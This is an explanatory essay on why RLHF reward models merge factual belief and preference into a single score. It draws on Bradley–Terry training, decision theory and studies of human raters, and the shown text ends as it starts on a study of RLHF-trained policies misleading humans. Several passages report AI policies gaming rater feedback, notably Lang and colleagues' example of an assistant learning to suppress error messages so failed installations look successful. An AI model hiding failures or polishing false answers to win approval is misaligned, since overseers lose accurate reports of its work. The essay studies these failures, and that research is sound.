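# Reward models that cannot separate factual knowledge from preference judgment

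## How one score comes to carry both facts and preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the pair a single score. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, adjusting it until its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns to score from people's choices between answers. People may prefer an answer for many reasons at once, such as that it is true, is clear, or looks thorough, and the reward model has to combine them all into one score.

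*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives an example of a reward model scoring a false answer above a true one. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box. One answer correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second changes one word of that sentence, so that it wrongly names quantum entanglement. A third, longer and more fluent, repeats the entanglement sentence and adds a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. A publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the true answer 4.48, the short false one 4.47 and the long false one 4.66.

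### From language model to reward model

A reward model starts life as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. As such a network reads, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final output layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers throw away that output layer and fit a linear layer with a single output in its place. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes the result as

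$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}\,\mathbf{W}_r$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}$ the hidden state at the answer's last token, and $\mathbf{W}_r$ a column of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The score is therefore a weighted sum. Whatever the network has computed about an answer, its truth included, can affect the score only by way of this sum.

The new layer starts untrained, so it needs examples of what people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that later work largely copied. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). The procedure has changed little since. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) still describes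 the single score at the last token as the standard approach, though the labels now come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

What turns pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ gives the form that reward models use:

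$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Training looks for the network weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, this amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

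$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the answer that the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeler rejected.

The cat scores show how the arithmetic goes. The long false answer leads the true one by 0.18, and $\sigma(0.18)$ is about 0.545, so a Bradley–Terry model with these scores would predict that people pick the false answer roughly 54 or 55 times in 100. If a labeler then picks the true answer, the loss is 0.79; if the labeler picks the false one, it is 0.61. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by three points costs only 0.05, which means that training works hardest on the pairs it gets wrong. (For this particular reward model the conversion is only an illustration. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, fitted it to separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and then combined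 these in a weighted sum. The policy still receives one number.)

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both cat scores leaves the prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. This matters especially for factual questions, because no value on the scale separates true answers from false ones, and a score of 4.66 could belong to either.

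### How the score steers a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The averaged penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly for the score will find answers that score well but don't help anyone.

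The penalty limits the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't undo it. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap of 0.18 between the long false answer and the true one multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they shift the odds in the same direction, so a nearly even preference in the reward model can become a consistent tendency in the policy to give the false answer.

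Best-of-N selection uses the same score without further training. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as sampling $N$ answers from the policy, scoring them all, and outputting the one with the highest score. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so an answer ahead by a hundredth of a point is chosen just as surely as one ahead by ten. Given the three cat answers, best-of-N returns the long false one every time.

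Nothing in this loop alerts developers to the problem. Lambert and Calandra point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward model, the policy and the tests developers use to evaluate the policy are not numerically linked, yet engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. A policy that moved from the superposition answer to the long entanglement answer would look like progress on the training chart.

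### Language models as judges

Because collecting human comparisons costs money, many developers now prompt an existing language model to compare answers instead. Such an LLM judge needs no new output layer. Lambert reproduces a prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, in which the judge must impartially compare two answers to a user's question, explain its reasoning briefly and then declare a winner or a tie. The prompt lists six factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) but does not specify how much accuracy should count.

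The prompt also contains no known correct answer to check against. In this "reference-free" grading, the judge has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can retrieve from its weights. A standard reward model has the same limitation because its only input is the prompt and the answer being scored.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, test reward models and LLM judges side by side as stand-ins for human preference. They use one dataset of 16,038 crowd votes and another of benchmark questions whose answers a program can verify. For the benchmark questions, they assume that an expert would always prefer the correct answer. That is reasonable for experts, but we can infer little from it about the crowd whose votes fill the other dataset, or about the labelers whose choices train a typical reward model.

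### Where the facts come in, and where the preferences do

A reward model gets most of its knowledge of the world from pretraining, the next-token stage that produced its base model. Lambert illustrates this with the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, without instruction tuning or RLHF, continues it with George W. Bush and then scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gives the same name in two tidy sentences. Post-training changed the style of the answer but not the fact. This is a single example, and it concerns language models that write answers, not reward models that score them. But a reward model inherits the same kind of network, and the amount of data used to train reward models also suggests that their knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports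 a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts, 45.6 per cent of which asked for open-ended text generation, and a dataset like that could not teach a network much physics.

The preferences come mainly from the comparison labels, which already mix factual and preference judgments. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT labelers to consider truthfulness along with the user's intention and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, labelers put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

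The loss receives each comparison as a single bit, which records which answer won but not why. When OpenAI evaluated its finished models, labelers used a separate checkbox for hallucination, the invention of facts, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no input for that label. Lambert describes a variant that keeps the same architecture and loss but uses pairs in which the chosen answer solves a problem correctly and the rejected one does not. With training, the score comes to track correctness. Since the formula is unchanged, the labels determine what the score measures.

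A score also doesn't usually show which words earned it. In Nikulkov's experiments, standard reward models that had read only the first half of each answer picked the better one between 48 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50. Nikulkov's modified training makes the running score readable. In one example, the user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One answer has a 10 where an 8 belongs, and the score drops sharply at the error. Another answer gets all ten numbers right but adds an eleventh, and the score drops there too. The first drop reflects a mathematical mistake and the second a failure to do what the user asked, but the score records both only as a decrease.

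As a first approximation, a reward model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its preferences from labelers' comparisons, and the two are combined in one score because the training loss does not distinguish between them. The stages overlap somewhat. Comparisons can teach a fact if labelers keep choosing the answer that contains it, and pretraining leaves the model with leanings that act like values.

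### Not knowing and not caring

The cat scores do not show why the false answer won. The hidden state may not distinguish superposition from entanglement as a description of the cat. The model's credence (the probability it gives to an answer being true) would then be about equal for both answers, and length would decide the ranking. Alternatively, the hidden state may register that the entanglement answer is false, but the final weighted sum may give that fact almost no weight. The first case can be called ignorance and the second indifference, as shorthand for two arrangements of a network that implies nothing about an inner life.

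The two short cat answers differ in a single word, so length and tone cannot explain the 0.01 gap between their scores. A reward model that had not learned the fact would produce a gap this small, but so would one that had learned it and did not reward correctness. By comparison, the extra clause in the long answer adds 0.19 to the score, though it adds no information about the cat. Scoring more pairs that differ on the same fact would not show which kind of reward model this is, since both would keep producing near-ties.

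*Epistemic Traps* (2026) formalises the same choice between a truthful answer that may be less fluent and a polished false one, and gives each a probability that the reward model favours it. The paper treats it as widely recognised that reward models often favour the polished answer. Those two probabilities are enough to model how a policy responds, but they would be the same whether the reward model could not detect the falsehood or detected it and gave it no weight.

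Lou and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty, the natural variation in people's preferences and a reward model's own lack of knowledge. They estimate the lack of knowledge by training three reward models with different random seeds and measuring how far their scores disagree. Wide disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is harder to interpret, because models that share a base and a training set can share a gap in their knowledge, and all three may then be wrong in the same way. Lou and colleagues concede that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart.

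The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. If the reward model could not tell the two cat answers apart, urging labelers to value accuracy will do little for questions like this one, since the network has no signal of falsehood to weight more heavily. It needs a better-informed base model, evidence to consult, or an answer key. If the signal is there and the score neglects it, different labels or a different weighting might make the score reflect it. The same distinction gives meaning to talk of a "world model" and a "preference model" inside one system. Training builds one network with one output, and we cannot tell from the loss function whether that network comes to hold two parts, so that someone could correct its facts without changing its preferences.

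## Can beliefs and values be recovered from a single score?

Suppose that a reward model did contain a belief about each answer and, apart from it, a weight on being right. The simplest way to write its score would be

$$r = w \cdot p + s$$

where $p$ is the credence that the answer is true, $w$ is the weight on truth, and $s$ covers everything else that people like or dislike in an answer, such as tone, length and tact. Real reward models need not work this way. The formula is a best case: if an observer can't recover beliefs and values from the scores of a grader this tidy, a messier grader will hardly be easier to read.

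The formula is also the expected value of an answer worth $s + w$ if it is true and $s$ if it is false, since $p(s+w) + (1-p)s = wp + s$. Choosing between two answers of uncertain truth therefore resembles choosing between two bets, and betting theory explains a good deal about what such choices reveal.

### Three graders that make the same choice

Take two answers, A and B, that contradict each other and are equally well written, so that $s$ is zero for both. Here are three graders that score them:

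| Grader | Credence in A | Credence in B | Weight on truth | A's lead | A's lead after evidence that B is true and A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.6 | +1 |

The credences in a row need not add up to one, since nothing in reward-model training makes them consistent. All three models score A higher by 0.6, which under the Bradley–Terry model means choosing it about 65% of the time. Model 1 has a large gap in credence and a modest weight on truth, while Model 2 has a small gap and a heavy weight. Model 3 has its credences reversed and a negative weight on truth, so the two errors cancel.

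If each grader now receives conclusive evidence that B is true and A is false, Model 1 switches to B and chooses it 73 times in 100, and Model 2 chooses it 95 times in 100. Model 3 still favours A, more strongly than before.

More comparisons would not have exposed the difference beforehand. An observer can reproduce any list of scores exactly by choosing any credences $p$ and any weight $w$, then setting $s = r - wp$ for each answer. Comparing only answers of equal style removes $s$ but leaves the product of $w$ and the gap in credence, and neither factor can be determined from the product alone.

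Style makes the choices even harder to interpret. If the original Model 1 gave B an extra 0.8 for a pleasant manner, A's lead of 0.6 would become a deficit of 0.2. B would then win 55 times in 100, although Model 1 would still assign A a credence of 0.9. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that Model 1's factual beliefs were wrong.

A change of belief separates the parts. Let $D_0$ be A's original lead, $D_A$ its lead after proof that A is the true answer, and $D_B$ its lead after proof that B is. Writing $\Delta s$ for A's advantage in style,

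$$D_A = w + \Delta s, \qquad D_B = -w + \Delta s,$$

so half the difference between these two leads is $w$, half their sum is $\Delta s$, and the original gap in credence is $(D_0 - \Delta s)/w$. For Model 1 with the well-mannered B, the three leads are −0.2, 0.2 and −1.8. They give a weight of 1, a style advantage of −0.8 and a credence gap of 0.6, which are the numbers that went in. Three measurements thus do what a million comparisons with fixed beliefs could not.

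The calculation works only if the evidence moves $p$ all the way to 0 or 1 without changing $w$ or $s$. Researchers try to approximate this by changing the answer key that a grader sees, but a real grader may only partly rely on the key, or may score an answer higher for resembling it.

### Ramsey, Savage and the problem of state-dependent utility

Decision theorists faced this difficulty long before reward models existed. *Ramsey and Savage*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a roommate who passes over a bet on Duke winning for a bet on a die that pays $5 more. The roommate may doubt Duke's chances, or may be almost certain Duke will win but desperately need the extra $5. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey compared isolating belief from desire to "separating two different co-operating forces". According to *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*, his theory starts from the practical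 concern that advice to believe something to a certain degree is of little use unless we can measure degrees of belief.

Ramsey's method begins with an event that works like a fair coin. If a person always finds the bet "$x$ if the event happens, $y$ if it doesn't" as good as the reverse, and has no other interest in the event, its probability for them must be one half. Ramsey then uses fifty-fifty bets on that event to measure how much the person values different prizes, because a sure prize that is exactly as good as an even gamble between two others lies midway between them in value. Once he has these values, he can work out the probability the person gives to any other event from the terms on which they would bet on it.

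Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. If a person's choices obey certain axioms, there are a probability $p_i$ for each state of the world and a utility function $u$ such that the person always chooses the act with the highest

$$\sum_i p_i\, u(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is what act $f$ pays in state $i$. The theorem appears to deliver just what a reader of reward scores would want, because the probabilities come out unique.

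They are unique only if a prize has the same value in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how little it takes to break the result. Choose any other probabilities $q_i$, as long as none is zero, and multiply and divide:

$$\sum_i p_i\, u(f_i) = \sum_i q_i \left[\frac{p_i}{q_i}\, u(f_i)\right]$$

The right-hand side describes a person with different beliefs, for whom the same prize is worth more in some states than in others. This person makes every choice that the original person makes, so no one can tell them apart from a record of their choices. For example, Baccelli gives Ramsey's coin-like event a probability of one third by making prizes worth 3/2 as much if it happens and 3/4 as much if it doesn't, since a third of 3/2 and two thirds of 3/4 are both one half. Stipulating that the person has no stake in the event doesn't help, because that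 assumes what is in doubt.

Suppose people can bet in two currencies, which trade one for one if an event happens, while the second is worth twice the first if it doesn't. Someone whose bets in the first currency imply a one-half chance of the event will place bets in the second that imply a one-third chance, without having changed their mind about anything.

Another example comes from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. In the version in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), an illness has paralysed a man, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If it would be worth twice as much, she will bet as if the odds of recovery were 0.2 to 0.9, and an observer who ignores the difference in value will infer that she believes the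 chance is 18 per cent. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

For a grader of answers, value is usually state-dependent. A confident tone improves a true answer but can do harm in a false one, and a mistake about a drug dose matters more than one about a film's release date. The weight $w$ therefore varies from answer to answer, so an observer would have to distinguish ignorance from indifference separately for each one.

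Some theorists consider the ambiguity harmless because both sets of beliefs predict the same choices, but Tsakas answers that people often want beliefs for other purposes. For example, an investor asks a property expert about future house prices to use the forecast, whatever the expert plans to buy. The same answer applies to reward models. The sum is enough for a developer who only needs to reproduce the labelers' rankings, but a developer who wants to correct a mistaken fact, or predict how the scores will behave when the policy writes about things no labeler checked, needs to know its parts separately.

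Tsakas and Baccelli both describe ways to separate beliefs from values, and both depend on getting beliefs to vary. Tsakas introduces a second uncertain event in which the person has no separate stake. For example, the sick man might have an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial, and his wife might think the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 40 per cent. An experimenter asks her to bet on which he received, supposing first that he recovers and then that he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which it was, so her bets reflect only her beliefs. She puts the chance of placebo at 20 per cent if he recovers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. Given the even chance of receiving either treatment, those figures are consistent with only one overall chance of recovery, 25 per cent, and Bayes' rule then gives a 10 per cent chance of recovery on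 the placebo. The method assumes that she updates correctly, which isn't a safe assumption for a reward model, although Tsakas describes how extra data could adjust for someone who doesn't.

Baccelli builds on a result by the economist Jacques Drèze about people who can influence the probabilities of events through the act they choose. Their beliefs can be identified if the acts produce as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. For an answer that is either true or false, this means two different credences with the same stakes, and the three-measurement calculation above uses the same kind of variation. Baccelli adds that influence isn't strictly necessary, because a cautious person who judges each act by the least favourable of several probability estimates also uses different probabilities for different acts. Both approaches assume that tastes don't change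 along with beliefs, which choices alone can't confirm.

### Mistakes that look like values

Unlike Savage's consistent chooser, labelers get tired, skim, and believe false things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about a person's goals without assuming that the person pursues them competently. They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases, limits and false beliefs.

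Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof is that for every reward function, some planner, however odd, turns it into the behaviour observed. A labeler who picks the false entanglement answer about Schrödinger's cat may value truth and be wrong about physics, may care only for polish and have judged it perfectly, or may even want false answers and have correctly spotted one. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict everything the labeler will do.

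Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together, and they find absurd explanations among the shortest. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, so they never make a mistake. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in exactly the wrong direction. It takes hardly any more code, since it only adds two minus signs.

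Model 3 in the table is such a mirror image. In general,

$$wp + s = (-w)(1-p) + (s + w),$$

so a grader that rewards truth and a grader that penalises it, with credences reversed, give every answer the same score. No sensible person would propose Model 3 as an account of a real labeler. The point is that we reject it because of what we already think about people, and the scores themselves give us no reason to.

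The simplicity result is less secure than the one-line theorem. It holds for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper can only partly define. The further claim that sensible explanations of human behaviour are long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They note, for example, that a proper description of someone's biases would have to specify why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. They argue for the modest conclusion that any system that infers preferences needs some "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal and a forgivable mistake. People must share such assumptions, because they do interpret one another, often in similar ways.

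Reward-model training already includes an assumption about how labelers make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they choose the better answer most of the time and err at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but the formula has no term for mistakes that most labelers share, so the reward model learns them as things people want.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

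Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what follows when the mistakes come from missing information. In their model the rater has stable values and applies them sensibly, but sees only some of what an AI system did. For an observation $o$, the rater considers each course of events that could lie behind it, weighs the value of each by how likely it seems, and compares the totals:

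$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')]\big)$$

Here $G$ is the true value of each course of events, $\mathbf{B}$ is a table of the rater's beliefs given each observation, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the rater chooses. For a written answer that is either true or false, $\mathbf{B}G$ reduces to $wp + s$, with the important difference that $p$ is the rater's probability that the answer is true.

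The rater's labels therefore already combine beliefs and values before the reward model sees any data. If a rater thinks a true answer has only a 30% chance of being correct, the reward model best predicts the rater's choices by scoring the answer as probably false. Even if the model's base network contains the right fact, it would have to produce scores that don't reflect that fact to fit the labels. More data of this kind would only make the model reproduce the rater's error more accurately.

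Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a software assistant that must install a graphics driver and the CUDA toolkit. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a short command that hides error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant could have skipped the step, or it could have tried, failed and hidden the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the assistant will learn to hide errors during training. In a second example, a successful installation is silent by default. A rater who is too suspicious of silence will push the assistant towards printing everything, even though the rater dislikes long logs.

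Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They define each by comparing one policy with another. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's results by more than the other policy's, and the results look better. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy's results by less than the other policy's, but the results are worse because the policy spends effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the rater observes, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't the best must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

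A policy's apparent quality minus its true quality equals the rater's average overestimate minus the rater's average underestimate. The policy that looks best has higher apparent quality and lower true quality than the policy that is best, so this difference is larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less, on average.

Even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, the rater's choices only sometimes determine the rater's values. Lang and colleagues show that they do in the example with long logs, up to a constant that makes no difference. They don't in the CUDA example. A successful installation there leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, so the choices determine only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks the outcomes are equally likely, values of 5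 and 5 fit the choices as well as values of 0 and 10, and a system that settles on the wrong pair could learn to hide errors from a rater who hates having them hidden. The general theorem is that two sets of values are indistinguishable when their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation and could arise from rewards attached to individual states.

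Lang and colleagues also ran a small experiment with simulated raters, comparing ordinary training with training that takes the rater's beliefs into account. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four settings. The corrected version found it in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory left the values ambiguous in that setting. They also prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs lead to only small errors about the values, provided that no ambiguity remains. The experiment used toy problems in which the researchers wrote the table of beliefs themselves. Nobody has such a table for a real labeler, and Lang and colleagues doubt that people hold beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about, or letting raters question the AI system about what it did.

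### The case for building them apart

All these results concern an observer who infers beliefs and values from choices. A designer can avoid this problem by representing the two separately, as expected utility theory does. The theory has one function for probabilities and another for values, and combines them only to make a choice. Learning a new fact changes the probabilities but not the values.

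Model-based reinforcement learning makes the same division in working software. Armstrong and Mindermann's own framework starts from a Markov decision process without its reward function, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Researchers call this a world model. It fully describes how the environment behaves but contains no goal. An engineer can correct a wrong probability by observing the environment, without asking what anyone wants, and can attach a different reward function to the same model.

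The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors want to take the separation further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system designed to have no goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions. They intend the system to help human researchers and to act as a guardrail on AI agents that pursue goals.

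A grader of answers built on these lines might take $p$ from a predictor trained only on evidence about the world. People would set $w$ openly, with different values for medical questions and small talk. Developers would fit $s$ to comparisons between answers whose truth they had already established, so that labelers' factual errors could not affect it. The score would still be a single number, but developers would know how it was computed and could replace any part. If this is feasible, the fused score is an engineering habit, kept because comparisons are cheap to collect and one network is convenient to train. Nothing in Ramsey, Savage, Armstrong and Mindermann, or Lang and colleagues counts against this approach.

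It is hard to find material for the value component that is free of facts. People say that an answer is helpful or accurate enough, rather than expressing preferences over states in a Markov decision process, and these judgments already mix facts with values. For example, whether advice about painkillers is helpful depends on what the painkillers do, and whether 3.14 is accurate enough for pi depends on what the reader is making and how much an error would matter to them. A component that scores helpfulness therefore needs a lot of knowledge about the world, and that knowledge can be wrong even when the separate predictor is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, because someone still has to decide which of a labeler's judgments are errors to correct and which are preferences to respect.

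This objection limits the modular design but doesn't defeat it. It is strong for words like "helpful" but weak for questions like whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement, where a predictor could provide the answer and labelers could judge only the prose. How much a designer can separate facts from preferences probably depends on the subject. Scientist AI is also still a proposal, so the argument for it rests on its design rather than a track record.

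### Three senses of "distinct"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three properties.

A grader's beliefs and values are distinct in its behaviour if its scores respond correctly when its information changes. Evidence that B is true should raise B's score by an amount that reflects how much weight the grader gives to truth, and should not change its judgments of tone. Models 1 and 2 pass this test and Model 3 fails it, although all three made the same choices before they received the evidence.

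Beliefs and values are represented separately in the network if researchers can find and alter its signal for truth separately from its signals for what people like. Behaviour does not settle this, and philosophers disagree about how much it shows even for people. Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that theorems like Savage's cannot tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that a person's actual beliefs might differ from those the theorem assigns, but holds that expected utility is still the best explanation of choices that fit it. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that two accounts can agree on every preference and still differ psychologically.

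The appeal to the best explanation seems weaker for a reward model. We have other grounds for thinking that people hold beliefs, whereas a network could imitate labelers' choices without ever computing a credence. However, researchers can probe a network's hidden states for a credence, which Ramsey could not do with a person.

Finally, beliefs and values are distinct in architecture if separate modules handle them, as in Scientist AI or in a reward that adds a fact checker's verdict to a preference score. This kind of distinctness is the easiest to verify because it is visible in the design, but it guarantees neither of the other two kinds. A system can contain an excellent fact checker but give its verdict so little weight that style still determines the reward, and its preference module can learn factual errors from the labels. Conversely, a single network might respond to new evidence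 exactly as a modular system would. An ordinary reward model has no separate modules, and experiments are needed to tell whether it has the other two kinds of distinctness.

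## Studies of human raters: what preference labels record about truth

A reward model learns from labelers' judgments, so it matters what their labels contain. In the notation of the last section, a labeler compares answers by $wp + s$, where $p$ is the labeler's own credence that an answer is true. If a confident tone raises both $p$ and $s$, the labeler favors a confident answer both for seeming more likely to be true and for being more likable.

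### How tone changes the errors that raters notice

To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure what raters believe separately from what they like. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did so with two groups of crowdworkers. One group imagined themselves as the user and scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The other marked each answer for the presence or absence of ten errors, including false claims, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models.

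Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Refusals lowered the score most, while false claims lowered it much less.

Raters may have given truth little weight in their overall scores partly because they weren't looking for errors. A separate group did the error-checking, and nobody had told the raters to look anything up. A false claim that they didn't notice could not lower their scores, however much they cared about truth. The error-checkers also gave overall scores, and theirs followed the errors more closely, which supports this explanation, although the checklist may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted them to care about. Even the error-checkers found facts hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on false claims.

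A second experiment changed the tone. Hidden instructions told the language models to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found false claims:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
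|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found false claims about a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found them twice as often in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

The researchers knew their own hypothesis and concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. They also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers, but it doesn't explain why the crowdworkers found more.

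Raters' beliefs about truth also shifted with their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual than usual, yet raters marked more factual errors in them. A rater who dislikes an answer also tends to believe it less, so $p$ and $s$ aren't independent quantities that the label adds together.

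### How much raters check

Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors and £0.30 to score a pair. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes checking each pair and less than a minute and a half scoring one. Labelers can record facts accurately, but careful checking costs far more than the usual rate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that verifying a single claim from scratch cost about $7.50, roughly ten times what Hosking and colleagues paid for checking a whole pair. The results were reliable. When two more annotators labelled 50 of the claims from the same evidence, all the verdicts agreed on 94 per cent of them.

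*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives more indirect evidence of how closely raters read. Fifty crowdworkers chose between pairs of AI answers, and four times for each rater, the researchers secretly presented the rejected answer as the one the rater had picked. Thirty-nine raters appeared to miss all four swaps, though some may have noticed one without objecting. A rater who had chosen an answer because of a claim they looked up would probably have noticed a swap. But the experiment tested only whether raters recognised their choices and did not measure whether they had checked any facts.

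Some reward models learn from the votes of ordinary chatbot users. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 per cent of respondents reported verifying chatbot answers some of the time but not always. Thirty-nine said they never did, and 14 said they always did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) finds that checking depends mainly on the person, and that existing trust in chatbots predicts it better than any other factor measured. Users who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. How well a set of labels reflects factual accuracy therefore probably depends a good deal on whom the developer recruits.

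Some developers let annotators check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling process that allows annotators to use search engines and leading language models, and prioritizes pairs with an objectively better answer. This should make the labels reflect factual correctness more often. But when an annotator relies on a language model's verdict, the label records that verdict, including any mistake in it.

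Annotators can also disagree about how much an error should count. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) re-examined existing human feedback and found plain mistakes, but also disagreements in which annotators objected to different flaws, such as missing information in one answer and misinformation in the other. In those cases, both annotators may have noticed both flaws but weighed them differently.

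### The dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training teaches policies to exploit these weaknesses, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming benchmark, it wrote code to solve a problem.

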